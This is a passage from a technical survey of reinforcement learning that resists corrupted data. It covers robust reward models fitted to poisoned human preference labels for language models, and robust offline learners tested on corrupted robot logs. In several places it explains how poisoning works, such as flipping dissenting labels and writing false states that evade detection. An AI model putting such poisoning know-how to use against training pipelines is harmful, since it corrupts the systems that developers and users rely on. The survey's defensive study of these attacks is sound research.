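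They instead propose a two-stage method that fits the dynamics by minimizing absolute residuals, discards the transitions that look like attacks, and fits least squares to the rest. The error is of order 1/√T plus a term that grows with the noise level and the number of misclassified transitions. The method removes large attacks easily but can miss small ones that look like noise, as a trimmed mean can.

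Even the noiseless result fails if the adversary edits the log. Suppose the adversary leaves the one-dimensional system alone after the second attack but changes the recorded −2.5 to 100. The log then contains a transition from −5 to 100 and another from 100 to −1.25. The second has a ratio of −0.0125 and a weight of 100, more than all the other weights combined, so the estimate becomes −0.0125. The method does not protect against false covariates, which is why the trimmed estimator of Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi drops whole states.

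Given many independent trajectories, the method of Kanakeri and Mitra tolerates both noise and edited states, but it does not recover the model exactly. If the adversary rewrites a fraction ε of the trajectories, the corruption error is of order d^(3/2)√ε, divided by a measure of how strongly the noise moves the system in the direction it moves least. Their theorem requires ε to be below order 1/d². With ten state variables and ε = 0.001, the numerator is already 1.

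## Reward models learned from corrupted preferences

The methods described so far use logged rewards, some of which may be false. Many tasks have no reward to record. People find it hard to score a summary or a conversation on a fixed scale, but they can usually say which of two they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the learner fits a reward model to such comparisons and then looks for a policy that does well under that model. Private datasets of comparisons usually come from crowdsourcing, and Mandal and colleagues list inaccurate answers, subjective opinions and deliberate manipulation among the risks.

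### Comparisons as logistic regression

Each sample is a pair of trajectories τ⁰ and τ¹ with a label, which is 1 if a person preferred τ¹ and 0 otherwise. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that

P(τ¹ preferred) = σ(r(τ¹) − r(τ⁰)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ),

where r(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory. A gap of 0 between the two totals gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

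Suppose the reward at step h is φ(s, a)ᵀθ_h. Stack the H feature vectors of a trajectory into one long vector φ(τ) with Hd entries, and stack the weights θ_h into θ in the same way. The total reward is then θᵀφ(τ), and the model becomes

P(τ¹ preferred) = σ(θᵀx), with x = φ(τ¹) − φ(τ⁰).

This is logistic regression with the feature difference x as the covariate. The reward cannot be fully recovered from comparisons, because adding 1 to every reward at some step changes no preference. The missing constant does not affect the choice of policy, since it changes every policy's expected total reward by the same amount.

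False labels distort one-sided comparisons the most. Suppose people compare two trajectories 1,000 times, the true reward gap is 0.5, and about 622 prefer the better trajectory. If an adversary flips 200 of those labels, 422 remain and the estimated gap is −0.31. Changing the vote share p by a small amount ρ moves the estimated gap by about ρ/(p(1−p)), which is 4ρ at p = 0.5 but 101ρ at p = 0.99. Once the gap exceeds log 99, or 4.6, fewer than 1% of people dissent. An adversary who can corrupt a fraction ε = 1% of the labels can then typically flip every dissenting one, so gaps of 5 and 50 can produce the same data.

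The learner may need to know how much better one trajectory is than another. Suppose trajectory A beats B by an unknown gap, and B beats D by 1. A policy that produces A with probability 0.1 and D otherwise is on average 0.4 worse than B if the gap is 5, but 4.1 better if the gap is 50.

### Filtering before trimming

Trimmed maximum likelihood applies directly to this regression, and Mandal and colleagues build their method around it. In the version dated July 2026, the method for uniform coverage has five steps:

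1. Split the pairs at random into three equal parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate the covariance matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ] robustly.
3. Multiply each x in the second part by Σ̂^(−1/2) and run a spectral filter on the results.
4. Fit θ to the surviving pairs by trimmed maximum likelihood, using the alternating algorithm.
5. Give every state and action in the third part the reward φ(s, a)ᵀθ̂_h, and run a corruption-robust offline method such as R-LSVI.

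The version Mandal and colleagues presented at AISTATS 2025 began with the trimmed fit and then ran the offline method. An adversary who rewrites trajectories creates false covariates, which trimming alone cannot handle, so the new version filters the covariates first. The rescaling affects only the filter, because step 4 computes likelihoods from the original x.

Estimating the covariance takes many samples. For Gaussian covariates, a number quadratic in the dimension is enough, but feature differences are not Gaussian. The estimator that Mandal and colleagues use needs a number of samples polynomial in (Hd)ᵗ, with t = log(1/ε). For Hd = 100 and ε = 0.01, (Hd)ᵗ is already about 1.6 billion. Their main theorem gives a sample size of order H^(3/2)d/ε², or a few million for H = d = 10 and the same ε, but this does not include the samples needed to estimate the covariance. The exponent in the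 running time also grows as ε shrinks.

Step 5 is easier than ordinary offline learning in one respect, because the learner computes the rewards itself. An adversary can falsify states and actions but cannot insert arbitrarily large rewards.

### Uniform coverage and the factor exp(2L)

Let L be an upper limit on the length of φ(τ). If each step's features have length at most 1, L is √H. Mandal and colleagues call the coverage uniform if the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is at least ξL.

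Taken literally, this condition never holds in a linear MDP. The next-state probabilities φ(s, a)ᵀμ(s′) sum to 1 over s′, so the vector w = Σ_{s′} μ(s′) satisfies φ(s, a)ᵀw = 1 for every state and action. At any given step, the feature vectors of both trajectories therefore have inner product 1 with w, so their difference is orthogonal to w and the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is zero. The condition makes sense only if it excludes such directions. Excluding them is safe because changing the weights along w adds the same constant to every policy's return.

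With this repair, the bound on the reward weights is

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C(ε/ξ) · exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for some constant C. The learner then loses at most f(ε) + 2√(Hd)·‖θ̂ − θ*‖, where f(ε) is the loss of the offline method in step 5. (Using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for both halves of the argument would improve √(Hd) to √H.) For R-LSVI, f(ε) is of order H³ε/ξ. Since exp(√log(1/ε)) grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε, Mandal and colleagues summarize the rate as ε^(1−o(1)).

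This summary treats L as a constant. If L = √H, the factor exp(2L) depends on the horizon as follows:

| Horizon H | exp(2√H) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 558 |
| 100 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |

The overview table in the July 2026 version omits the factor, as does a second copy of the proof in the appendix, apparently left from an earlier draft. An example with H = 100 and d = 10 shows how much the factor matters. The eigenvalues of Σ sum to at most 4H and there are about Hd of them, so the smallest is at most about 4/d and ξ is at most about 0.04. Ignoring C and the slowly growing factor, the loss due to the reward weights is below 100, the largest possible loss, only if ε is below about 10⁻¹⁰. The factor is harmless for single-step problems, such as choosing one response to a question.

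The exponential factor comes from the curvature of the logistic log-likelihood, which is p(1−p) for a comparison with win probability p. This curvature shrinks like e^(−|u|) for a gap u, and the proof uses its smallest possible value. The proof also assumes that the fitted gaps are at most L, although the alternating algorithm searches over weights of length up to √(Hd). Such weights allow gaps of up to H√d, or 316 in the example, which would make the factor far larger.

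Some of this sensitivity is real, as the gaps of 5 and 50 showed. But a log that links A to B through many trajectories of intermediate quality contains close comparisons, which allow a much more precise estimate of the gap. A proof based on the average curvature in each direction, instead of the smallest, could give a far better bound for such data.

The bound also raises the question of what filtering and trimming contribute, because ordinary logistic regression can match it. The feature map is known, so the learner can discard any pair whose x is longer than 2L. The argument for least squares with bounded rewards then carries over. Each record's gradient is at most 2L long, so replacing εN records changes the average gradient by at most 4Lε. If c is the smallest value of p(1−p) over the weights that the learner considers, the clean log-likelihood has a curvature of at least about cξL in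 every direction. The fitted weights therefore move by at most about

4Lε/(cξL) = 4ε/(cξ),

apart from sampling error. This has the same ε/ξ, and the exponential reappears in 1/c. But the learner needs no covariance estimate, no filter and no value for ε. Filtering can still pay off when the clean feature differences spread evenly over many directions, because false pairs must then be unusual to do much damage. The bound of Mandal and colleagues does not capture that advantage.

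### A confidence set for partial coverage

Without uniform coverage, a single estimate of θ can be badly wrong in directions that the data barely cover. Suppose a log holds 10,000 comparisons among three options. In 9,990 of them, people compared A with B, and A won 90%. In the other ten, C beat A every time. The fitted reward puts C as far above A as the limit on θ allows, so a learner that maximizes it picks C, even though an adversary with ε = 1% could have written all ten records that favor C.

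Mandal and colleagues therefore keep every θ whose average log-likelihood is within a margin of the fitted θ's. Apart from a sampling term, the margin is 6εH√d. H√d limits how much the log-likelihood of one comparison can differ between two candidates, so an ε-fraction of false comparisons can shift the average difference by about εH√d.

If reward gaps in the example cannot exceed 5, the margin is 6 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.3. Setting C's reward 5 below A's lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.005, so the set contains rewards with this gap. Every reward in the set still places A at least 0.18 above B, so A has a much better worst case than C.

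Their algorithm looks for the θ in the set that minimizes

max_π V^π(θ) − V^ref(θ),

where V^ref is the value of a reference policy. It then plans with that θ. Subtracting the reference value removes the constants that comparisons cannot reveal. Otherwise the search could lower the objective simply by reducing every reward by the same amount.

Planning with the minimizing θ differs slightly from choosing the policy with the best worst case. In the example, A and C tie at the minimum, so a planner that treats this θ as the true parameter could choose either. R-LSVI would still choose A, because it penalizes C for having so few records in the log.

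A relative condition number κ takes the place of ξ in the guarantee. It compares the covariance of feature differences in the data with the covariance that would result if one trajectory of each pair came from the comparison policy. Let K be the largest value of 1/(p(1−p)) over the possible comparisons. The uncertainty about the reward then contributes a loss of order

K√κ · √(εH) d^(1/4).

The square root of ε appears because a log-likelihood is flat near its maximum. An error of size t in the gaps lowers the log-likelihood by an amount proportional to t², so a margin proportional to ε allows errors proportional to √ε. K also grows exponentially with the largest possible gap, from about 150 if gaps can reach 5 to about 22,000 if they can reach 10.

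### What value-only access costs

The function to minimize is convex in θ because it is a maximum of linear functions minus another linear function. Gradient descent over the confidence set would find the minimum if the learner could compute gradients, but R-LSVI returns only a policy and an estimate of its value, and that estimate can be wrong by f(ε).

The learner can estimate a slope by moving θ a small distance t in a random direction, running R-LSVI again and dividing the change in value by t. If each value can be off by f, the slope can be off by 2f/t. For f = 0.01, that is 0.02 when t = 1 and 2 when t = 0.01. A larger t reduces this error but increases another, of order t, because the slope then reflects a wider region around θ. Choosing t = √f balances the two and gives a total error of order √f. R-LSVI's loss under partial coverage is of order √ε, which makes f of order √ε and the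 total error of order ε^(1/4).

A gradient would avoid the second square root. For a convex function of this kind, a subgradient (a gradient that also works at corners) is the vector of average features that the best policy visits. Mandal and colleagues build a second offline method that returns this vector along with the policy. It treats planning as a saddle-point problem, in which the learner maximizes an objective over one set of variables while minimizing it over another, and it uses robust means to estimate the gradients. Its guarantee needs a finite κ and also a limit G on the generalized coverage ratio,

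mᵀ Σ_avg⁻² m ≤ G,

where m is the comparison policy's average feature vector and Σ_avg is the covariance of the summed features of the two trajectories in a pair.

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the three results compare as follows:

| Coverage | Corruption term | Calls to the offline method | Calls for H = d = 10, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ξ | (H³ + √(Hd)·e^(2L)) ε^(1−o(1))/ξ | 1 | 1 |
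| Relative condition number, κ | H²dK√(κε) + H^(5/4)d^(3/4)(κε)^(1/4) | H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ | 3 × 10¹² |
| Generalized ratio, G | GKH²d^(3/2)√ε | 1/(εG) | 100 for G = 1 |

Running R-LSVI trillions of times is impractical, so the subgradient matters even more for computation than for accuracy. With H = d = 10 and κ = G = 1, and ignoring K and other constants, the √ε bound is smaller than the ε^(1/4) bound only for ε below about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

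Coverage can also reverse the comparison. In a one-step table where the best action makes up 5% of the data, κ is about 20 and G is about 400. Mandal and colleagues note that the two conditions are not directly comparable for general features, and they leave further study of the preference setting to future work.

Both methods for partial coverage rely on the value being convex in θ, which linear rewards guarantee. If the reward model were a neural network, this part of the proof and the regression theory would no longer hold.

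### Several agents with different preferences

In a Markov game, n agents act at the same time, and the next state depends on all their actions. Each agent has its own reward, so a policy that suits one may hurt another. The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of independent policies from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. The Nash gap measures how far a set of policies is from this goal by adding up what each agent could gain from its best deviation.

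Nika and colleagues learn such policies from comparisons in which each pair of trajectories has n labels, one per agent. They extend the linear MDP to joint actions. An adversary who rewrites one sample can falsify all n labels, but the corrupted fraction for each agent is still ε, so the learner can run a separate trimmed maximum likelihood fit for each agent.

With uniform coverage, the learner draws a ball of radius about ε^(1−o(1))/ξ around each agent's fitted weights. The most and least favourable weights in the ball give an upper and a lower estimate of every reward. For a given joint policy, robust regressions turn these into an upper estimate of the return each agent could get by deviating and a lower estimate of its return under the joint policy. The learner adds up the differences across agents and picks the joint policy with the smallest total.

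Two coverage conditions are necessary here. Comparisons reveal rewards only through feature differences, so the differences must cover every direction. Transitions depend on the features of single steps, so these need coverage of their own. If ξ_R and ξ_P are the respective constants, the corruption term in the Nash gap is of order

(1/ξ_R + 1/ξ_P) · Hn · ε^(1−o(1)).

It grows with n because the gap is a sum over agents. The bound shows no counterpart to exp(2L), although each agent's reward is estimated by the same kind of logistic regression.

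Covering every joint action is unrealistic for more than a few agents, since five agents with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state. Nika and colleagues therefore also consider unilateral coverage, which requires data only on a Nash equilibrium and on deviations from it by one agent at a time. In the same example, a deterministic equilibrium would require data on 16 joint actions per state. Data on the equilibrium alone would not be enough, because the learner must check that no agent can gain by deviating.

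The learner now needs a worst-case reward from a confidence set, as in the single-agent problem, and again needs a gradient to find it. Nika and colleagues know of no counterpart for Markov games to the saddle-point method of Mandal and colleagues. Instead, they use the fact that a true equilibrium has nearly the smallest possible gap under every reward in the set. The gradient at the equilibrium can then stand in for the gradient at the learner's current policy, and the feature differences in the data approximate it. This avoids dividing noisy value differences by a small step, so the rate is √ε instead of ε^(1/4). With enough gradient steps, the corruption term is of order

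(1/√C_R + 1/√C_P) · H^(5/2) n d^(3/4) √ε,

where C_R and C_P measure unilateral coverage of rewards and transitions. For two agents, H = d = 10 and both coefficients equal to 1, this is below the largest possible gap of 20 only if ε is below about 8 × 10⁻⁶.

Neither method is practical, because both search over all joint policies. Two agents with four actions in each of ten states have 4²⁰, or about a trillion, deterministic joint policies for a single step. Finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally hard in general even when the game is fully known. Nika and colleagues therefore turn to coarse correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal may coordinate the agents. For example, a traffic light coordinates drivers, and each driver does at least as well by obeying it as by deciding in advance to ignore it.

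Such an equilibrium is much easier to compute. At each step of the backward recursion, the learner solves a saddle-point problem with Optimistic Hedge, an algorithm that repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that have done well. Running it for T rounds adds an error of order Hn²/T and leaves the corruption term unchanged. The whole algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than searching over all policies.

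Nika and colleagues also give two reasons for keeping to linear rewards. Ye and colleagues' measure ζ handles general functions, but it sums shifts in rewards and next values, and preference data contain no rewards. A likelihood approach would need a corruption-robust estimator for models beyond generalized linear ones, and Nika and colleagues knew of none.

### A separate error term for each comparison

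A method called R³M handles neural-network rewards in practice, though with weaker guarantees. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every comparison and give each one a shift b_i that can explain away a false label. If u_i is the fitted reward of the preferred trajectory minus that of the other, they minimize

Σ_i [ −log σ(u_i + b_i) + λ|b_i| ].

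The penalty λ, between 0 and 1, keeps most shifts at zero. For a fixed reward model, the best shift is

b_i = max( log(1/λ − 1) − u_i, 0 ),

so training alternates between this formula and an ordinary gradient step on the reward model, at almost no extra cost.

In ordinary logistic regression, the gradient of a comparison's log-likelihood with respect to u_i is 1 − σ(u_i), which approaches 1 when the model assigns the label a probability near 0. A positive shift holds this gradient at λ. With λ = 0.5, this limit applies to every label whose probability under the model is below 0.5, while with λ = 0.9 it applies only when u_i < −2.2. In the latter case, it reduces a gradient between 0.9 and 1 to 0.9. Like Huber regression, R³M limits a doubtful record's influence but never discards the record. It has no specific protection against false trajectories.

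Bukharin and colleagues prove a guarantee for one-step problems with S states and A actions. If an ε-fraction of the comparisons have bounded nonzero shifts, the mean squared error of the fitted reward gaps is at most of order

K²(ε + SA/N),

where K now also allows for the size of the shifts. The error vanishes if the number of false labels grows more slowly than N. If ε stays fixed, an error of order K√ε remains in the gaps, which is worse than the nearly linear rate of trimmed maximum likelihood.

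However, the theorem gives no reason to prefer R³M to an ordinary fit, because the estimator it covers is ordinary maximum likelihood with bounded rewards. The theorem sets the penalty weight to 1/N on a log-likelihood averaged over N comparisons, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above. A unit of shift then adds 1 to the penalty but less than 1 to the log-likelihood, so every b_i is zero.

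The case for λ below 1 rests on experiments. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots in the PyBullet physics simulator, using labels computed from the true reward and then distorted. In one set of tests, they flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest reward gaps, about 6%, 12.5% or 25% of each batch. Others used noisier choices or a simulated judge who gave more weight to the end of a trajectory. The table gives some of the average returns over ten random seeds, as a fraction of what a learner with the true reward achieved:

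| Robot and distortion | Ordinary fit | R³M |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, 6% of clearest labels flipped | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Half-cheetah, 25% of clearest labels flipped | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Ant, 25% of clearest labels flipped | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Ant, moderately noisy choices | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Hopper, moderately noisy choices | 0.41 | 0.65 |

R³M had the higher average in every setting except the first row, but the spread between seeds was often as large as the difference between the methods. Both methods largely failed when a quarter of the clearest labels were flipped. Most of these distortions also fall outside the theory, which assumes sparse errors. Noisy choices and short-sighted judgements affect labels throughout the data, so the errors they cause need not be sparse.

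For language models, Bukharin and colleagues added the shifts to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on existing human preferences about dialogue and summaries. Claude 3 Sonnet then judged the outputs against those of the model before preference training. R³M won 64.1% of comparisons on dialogue and 62.1% on summaries, while plain DPO won 59.9% and 57.7%. They also tried training once, dropping the comparisons that fit the model least well, and training again. This did about as well as R³M on summaries (62.6%) but worse on dialogue (55.1%), and it took twice the computation.

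Each win rate is measured on 800 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. If the two rates were independent, the gains over DPO would be less than two standard errors of the difference. Using the same prompts for both methods may make the comparison somewhat more precise.

R³M assigned positive shifts to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. Claude 3 agreed with the human label less often on these comparisons than on the rest, which suggests that the shifts identify doubtful labels. They cannot distinguish mistakes from minority opinions, since both contradict the fitted reward. When Bukharin and colleagues flipped additional labels at random, R³M still outperformed DPO at every rate they tried, by a larger margin on summaries than on dialogue.

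## Tests with neural networks on corrupted offline datasets

The bounds for linear methods rely on a known feature map and on coverage constants computed from it. A neural network learns its features from the corrupted data, so ξ and κ are unknown, and a false record can distort the features as well as the weights. Evidence about such networks comes mainly from experiments in which researchers corrupt a clean dataset, train a network on it and test the learned policy in the clean environment. Zhang and colleagues ran similar tests online with filtered policy gradients.

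### Thirty per cent corruption on three simulated robots

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, ran an offline comparison that several later papers build on. They used logs of three MuJoCo robots (half-cheetah, walker and hopper) from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. In each test they corrupted one element of 30% of the transition tuples, in one of two ways:

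- **Random.** They added uniform noise of up to one standard deviation to each dimension of the state, action or next state, or replaced the reward with a random number between −30 and 30.
- **Optimized.** They used gradient descent to find the state, action or next state, within the same limits, to which a value function trained on clean data gave the lowest value. For rewards, they simply reversed the sign.

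A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. Averaged over the three robots, with four random seeds each, some of the results were:

| Corrupted element | Behavioral cloning, random | EDAC, random | IQL, random | RIQL, random | IQL, optimized | RIQL, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 21.5 | 1.0 | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Action | 25.7 | 77.1 | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
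| Reward | 23.8 | 15.2 | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next state | 23.8 | 0.7 | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |

Behavioral cloning imitates the recorded actions and ignores rewards, so it loses little to corruption but never scores well. EDAC, then a leading method on clean data, trains many value networks and follows a pessimistic estimate. It did best of these four on random false actions but collapsed on false states and next states, and on the walker even a 10% corruption rate did serious damage. Its pessimism is meant for actions missing from the data, whereas the penalty in R-LSVI also allows for an ε-fraction of false records.

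### Why implicit Q-learning held up

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) was the most robust of the existing methods in the main comparison. It fits three networks:

1. Q(s, a) is a regression on r + γV(s′).
2. V(s) is a regression on Q(s, a) that gives errors a weight of 0.7 when Q is above V and 0.3 when it is below, so V leans towards the better recorded actions.
3. The policy imitates the recorded actions, each with weight exp(β(Q − V)), where β = 3.

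A wrong value estimate can therefore change only how strongly the policy imitates an action in the dataset. EDAC instead trains its policy to choose any action with a high estimated value, including actions whose estimates are badly wrong.

Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by corrupting each of the four elements independently in 10% of the tuples, so that about 34% of tuples had at least one corrupted element. When they replaced the imitation step with a policy that follows the gradient of Q, the score fell nearly to zero, far below that of behavioral cloning. Removing the asymmetric regression in step 2 lowered the score much less.

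They also prove that corruption costs IQL at most

(2R_max/(1−γ)²) √(Mζ/N)

relative to IQL trained on clean data, apart from imitation errors. Here R_max bounds the rewards, M is a coverage constant and ζ is a variant of the cumulative corruption measure of Ye and colleagues. The proof assumes that the learner has already found the optimal value function, which is the step that corrupted next states disrupt most. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 20,000R_max, while no policy can lose more than 200R_max, so the bound is informative only if ζ/N is below 0.0001.

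The theorem also cannot apply to the robot tasks, because their actions are continuous. Its ζ includes, for each recorded state, the ratio between how often each possible action appears in the log and how often the original policy would choose it. Almost every possible action is absent from the log, so this ratio is infinite even when the data are clean.

### The robust parts of RIQL

Robust IQL (RIQL) adds a robust loss, a quantile over several value networks and normalized states. The loss for an error x in Q is the Huber loss,

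x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise.

With δ = 1, an error of 100 contributes a gradient of magnitude 1 instead of 100. This is Huber regression, which limits the influence of corrupted labels but offers no protection against corrupted covariates. Consistent with this, the loss helped most in the experiments with corrupted rewards and next states, which change the label r + γV(s′), and less with corrupted states and actions, which are covariates.

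Corrupted next states are especially harmful because they produce extreme labels. Yang and colleagues found that corrupting next states made the tails of the label distribution much heavier, while corrupting rewards did not. Their proof for the Huber loss allows heavy-tailed noise but requires it to average to zero. An adversary who consistently lowers the recorded values violates this condition, and an error then remains however large N is.

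RIQL's second change is to train three or five Q networks and use a low quantile of their estimates in steps 2 and 3. If five networks give 10, 40, 50, 55 and 60, the minimum is 10, the 0.1-quantile is 22 and the 0.25-quantile is 40. Standard IQL uses the minimum of two networks. The minimum helps with most kinds of corruption, but when next states are false, it feeds into the next round of labels and the estimates can sink without limit. A single network did better in that case, and a low quantile is a compromise between the minimum and a single network.

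The networks tend to disagree more on corrupted records, so the quantile lowers those records' estimated values and reduces their influence on the policy. With β = 3, lowering Q by 1 relative to V divides a record's weight by about 20. The quantile resembles the pessimistic penalty, except that it applies to actions in the data. It also resembles the median of means, a classical estimator that splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. False records that reach only a minority of the groups cannot move that median far. But RIQL's networks all train on the same records, so false records reach every network.

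The third change subtracts the mean from each state variable and divides by the standard deviation, neither of which is a robust statistic. Adding uniform noise of up to one standard deviation to 30% of states, and to no next states, raises the pooled standard deviation by only about 2.5%. But in a log of 200,000 tuples, a single state a million standard deviations from the mean would raise it about 1,600-fold. Using a median and a trimmed measure of spread instead would avoid this.

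Removing any of the three changes lowered RIQL's average score on the walker and hopper when each element was corrupted in 20% of tuples. Removing the Huber loss lowered it the most. Normalization helped with all four elements, while the quantile was more useful for states and actions. In the main random tests, 59% of RIQL's total gain over IQL came from the tests with corrupted next states. The changes add little computation, raising the time per training epoch from about 8.7 seconds to 9.2.

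### How demanding the attacks were

A corruption rate of 30% is far above what the theorems for linear methods allow. But the corruption in these experiments falls on random tuples, so the effective contamination stays near 30% everywhere. RIQL's scores therefore don't show that it would withstand a concentration attack.

The reward attacks also do not change which policy is best under the expected rewards. Replacing 30% of rewards with random numbers centred on zero multiplies the expected reward of every state-action pair by 0.7, and reversing the sign of 30% multiplies it by 0.4. With enough data, ordinary averages would therefore still rank policies correctly. These tests measure tolerance to noise more than resistance to an adversary who favours one action over another.

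The optimized attacks were not always harder than the random ones. RIQL scored 52.2 on optimized false states and 39.4 on random ones. The attack minimizes the value estimates of a separately trained EDAC agent, so it doesn't adapt to the learner being tested. Optimized actions were clearly harder than random ones. When Yang and colleagues doubled the perturbation limit for these actions to two standard deviations, RIQL's score fell from 66.1 to 7.9 on the walker and from 63.6 to 23.8 on the hopper.

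RIQL also had an advantage in tuning. Its authors searched 24 combinations of the number of networks, the quantile and δ, and used nine different combinations in the 12 random tests, depending on the robot and the corrupted element. IQL's own two settings stayed fixed throughout. A real offline learner would not know which element someone had corrupted and could not compare settings in a clean environment. (The paper is also inconsistent about δ: its formula makes a small δ resemble the absolute error, but its appendix describes a small δ as close to the squared error.)

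The ranking depends on the task too. On four AntMaze datasets, in which a robot earns a reward only for reaching a goal in a maze, Yang and colleagues lowered the corruption rate to 20% and the state noise to 0.3 standard deviations because the learners were more sensitive to corruption there. RIQL averaged 34.5 and IQL 19.4. Behavioral cloning and the Decision Transformer (DT), which predicts actions from a stretch of past states, actions and rewards, both scored zero. On the three robots, however, DT averaged 51.1 with random false states, compared with RIQL's 39.4, because it can use earlier states when the current one is false.

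### Weighting suspect records

The uncertainty weights of Ye and colleagues also have a neural-network version. In the tests on the three robots, this version raised the average of MSG, another method with many value networks, from 17.0 to 34.0 under random corruption and from 13.7 to 20.0 under optimized corruption. Both improved averages are still below plain IQL's.

*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*, by a separate group (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), introduces TRACER, a method built on RIQL's losses. TRACER estimates a probability distribution over each action value instead of a single number. The exact posterior distribution would be too hard to compute, so TRACER uses variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to approximate it. The method trains networks to predict each recorded element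 (state, action or reward) from the action value and the other elements.

Each prediction is a Gaussian with its own variance. The loss divides the squared error by that variance but also penalizes a large variance, so the network can give less weight to a record it cannot predict. TRACER then measures the entropy (spread) of the action-value distribution and gives less weight to records with high entropy. The paper reports better results than several earlier methods, both when one element is corrupted and when several are.

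High entropy is an uncertain sign of corruption, because rare but genuine records can also have it. Ye and colleagues avoid part of this problem by computing weights from states and actions alone. TRACER's action-value distribution takes the recorded reward as an input, so an unusual but true reward may lower a record's weight. This is similar to how trimming removed the real breakdowns from the machine log.

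### A small clean dataset

As with the two-action log, a small number of verified records can resolve ambiguities in the corrupted data. This matters most once ε reaches one half, because half the log can then consist of trajectories from a different MDP. The log alone can't be used to identify the real half, but adding fifty verified trajectories may be enough.

Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, use verified trajectories to weight the rest. They train a classifier to distinguish the clean reference set from the main dataset. If it gives trajectory τ a probability c(τ) of coming from the reference set, the weight is

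w(τ) = c(τ)/(1 − c(τ)), limited to between 0.001 and 2.

With a perfect classifier and equal numbers of examples from both sets, this ratio is the density of τ in clean data divided by its density in the main dataset. If 40% of the main dataset's trajectories are false and look nothing like clean ones, clean trajectories have a ratio of 1/0.6, or 1.67, and false ones have a ratio of zero. Weighted imitation therefore approximates imitation of the clean data, and the learner does not need to know ε.

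The paper's error bound requires the upper limit on the weights to be at least 1/(1−ε), although the paper presents the bound as independent of ε. The experiments use a limit of 2, which is high enough only up to ε = 0.5. For ε = 0.8 the limit would have to be at least 5, which would raise the factor multiplying the classifier's error in the bound from 9 to at least 36. The bound also covers only Huber contamination, not strong contamination.

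The reference set held 20% of the expert trajectories, and the corrupted fraction of the main dataset ranged from 20% to 100%. On the half-cheetah, the weighted method kept its return above 10,000 even when every training trajectory had noisy actions, while the return from ordinary cloning fell to about 2,500. The theory does not explain this result, because at 100% corruption the weights can only emphasize some corrupted trajectories over others.

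Pandian and Baheri ran each test with five seeds but did not compare their method with behavior cloning on the reference set alone. If the expert trajectories in that set are enough to learn from, the corrupted data may add nothing. The tests with corrupted rewards are weak evidence of robustness because cloning does not use rewards. The state noise was also small, at 0.05 standard deviations.

### Filtering and repair

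Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) test filtering most directly in *ADG*, a paper that shares authors with RIQL. They corrupted 30% of the states in the three robots' logs, then removed exactly the corrupted samples, more accurately than any real filter could. The learners still did not fully recover their clean-data scores, especially with only a tenth of the data.

Perfect filtering is not enough because it breaks up trajectories. Each state usually belongs to two transitions, so removing 30% of states at random leaves about 49% of transitions. Ten consecutive states have a less than 3% chance of all surviving. Methods that learn from sequences, such as DT, failed on the incomplete trajectories.

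ADG therefore repairs suspect records instead of deleting them. It uses diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise:

1. Add enough noise to every stretch of trajectory to mask most of the difference between clean and corrupted records, and train a first model on the result.
2. Use this model to estimate how much noise each original record contains, and flag the records above a threshold.
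3. Train a second model on the unflagged records and use it to reconstruct the flagged ones.

The table shows scores before and after repair, averaged over 12 datasets that cover the three robots, a simulated kitchen and a robotic hand. RDT is a robust version of DT that also corrects actions and rewards during training.

| Learner | False states, random | States, actions and rewards, random | False states, optimized | States, actions and rewards, optimized |
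|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 33.6 → 42.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 27.5 → 39.4 |
| DT | 45.0 → 58.3 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 |
| RDT | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 55.7 | 51.3 → 57.6 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

Without repair, RIQL scored below plain IQL in three of the four settings, which casts doubt on how far its earlier advantage carries over. These tests differed from the earlier ones in that one false state corrupts two transitions and many of the datasets were much smaller. The results are also noisy. On the hopper with optimized false states, RIQL averaged 41.2 with a standard deviation of 22.7 over four seeds, so its standard error is about 11, which is larger than the gap to IQL's 51.0.

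Repair also has limits. ADG's theory assumes Gaussian noise, and its detection signal grows with the square of the noise level, so an adversary who writes plausible false states could evade detection. Liu and colleagues found repair broadly competitive with perfect filtering for value-based learners such as IQL, but its clearest advantage was for sequence models, which need unbroken trajectories.

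*Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025) scores whole episodes and keeps the best ones, without trying to detect false data. This can remove poor demonstrations, but if the scores depend on recorded rewards, an adversary can get false episodes selected by inflating their rewards.

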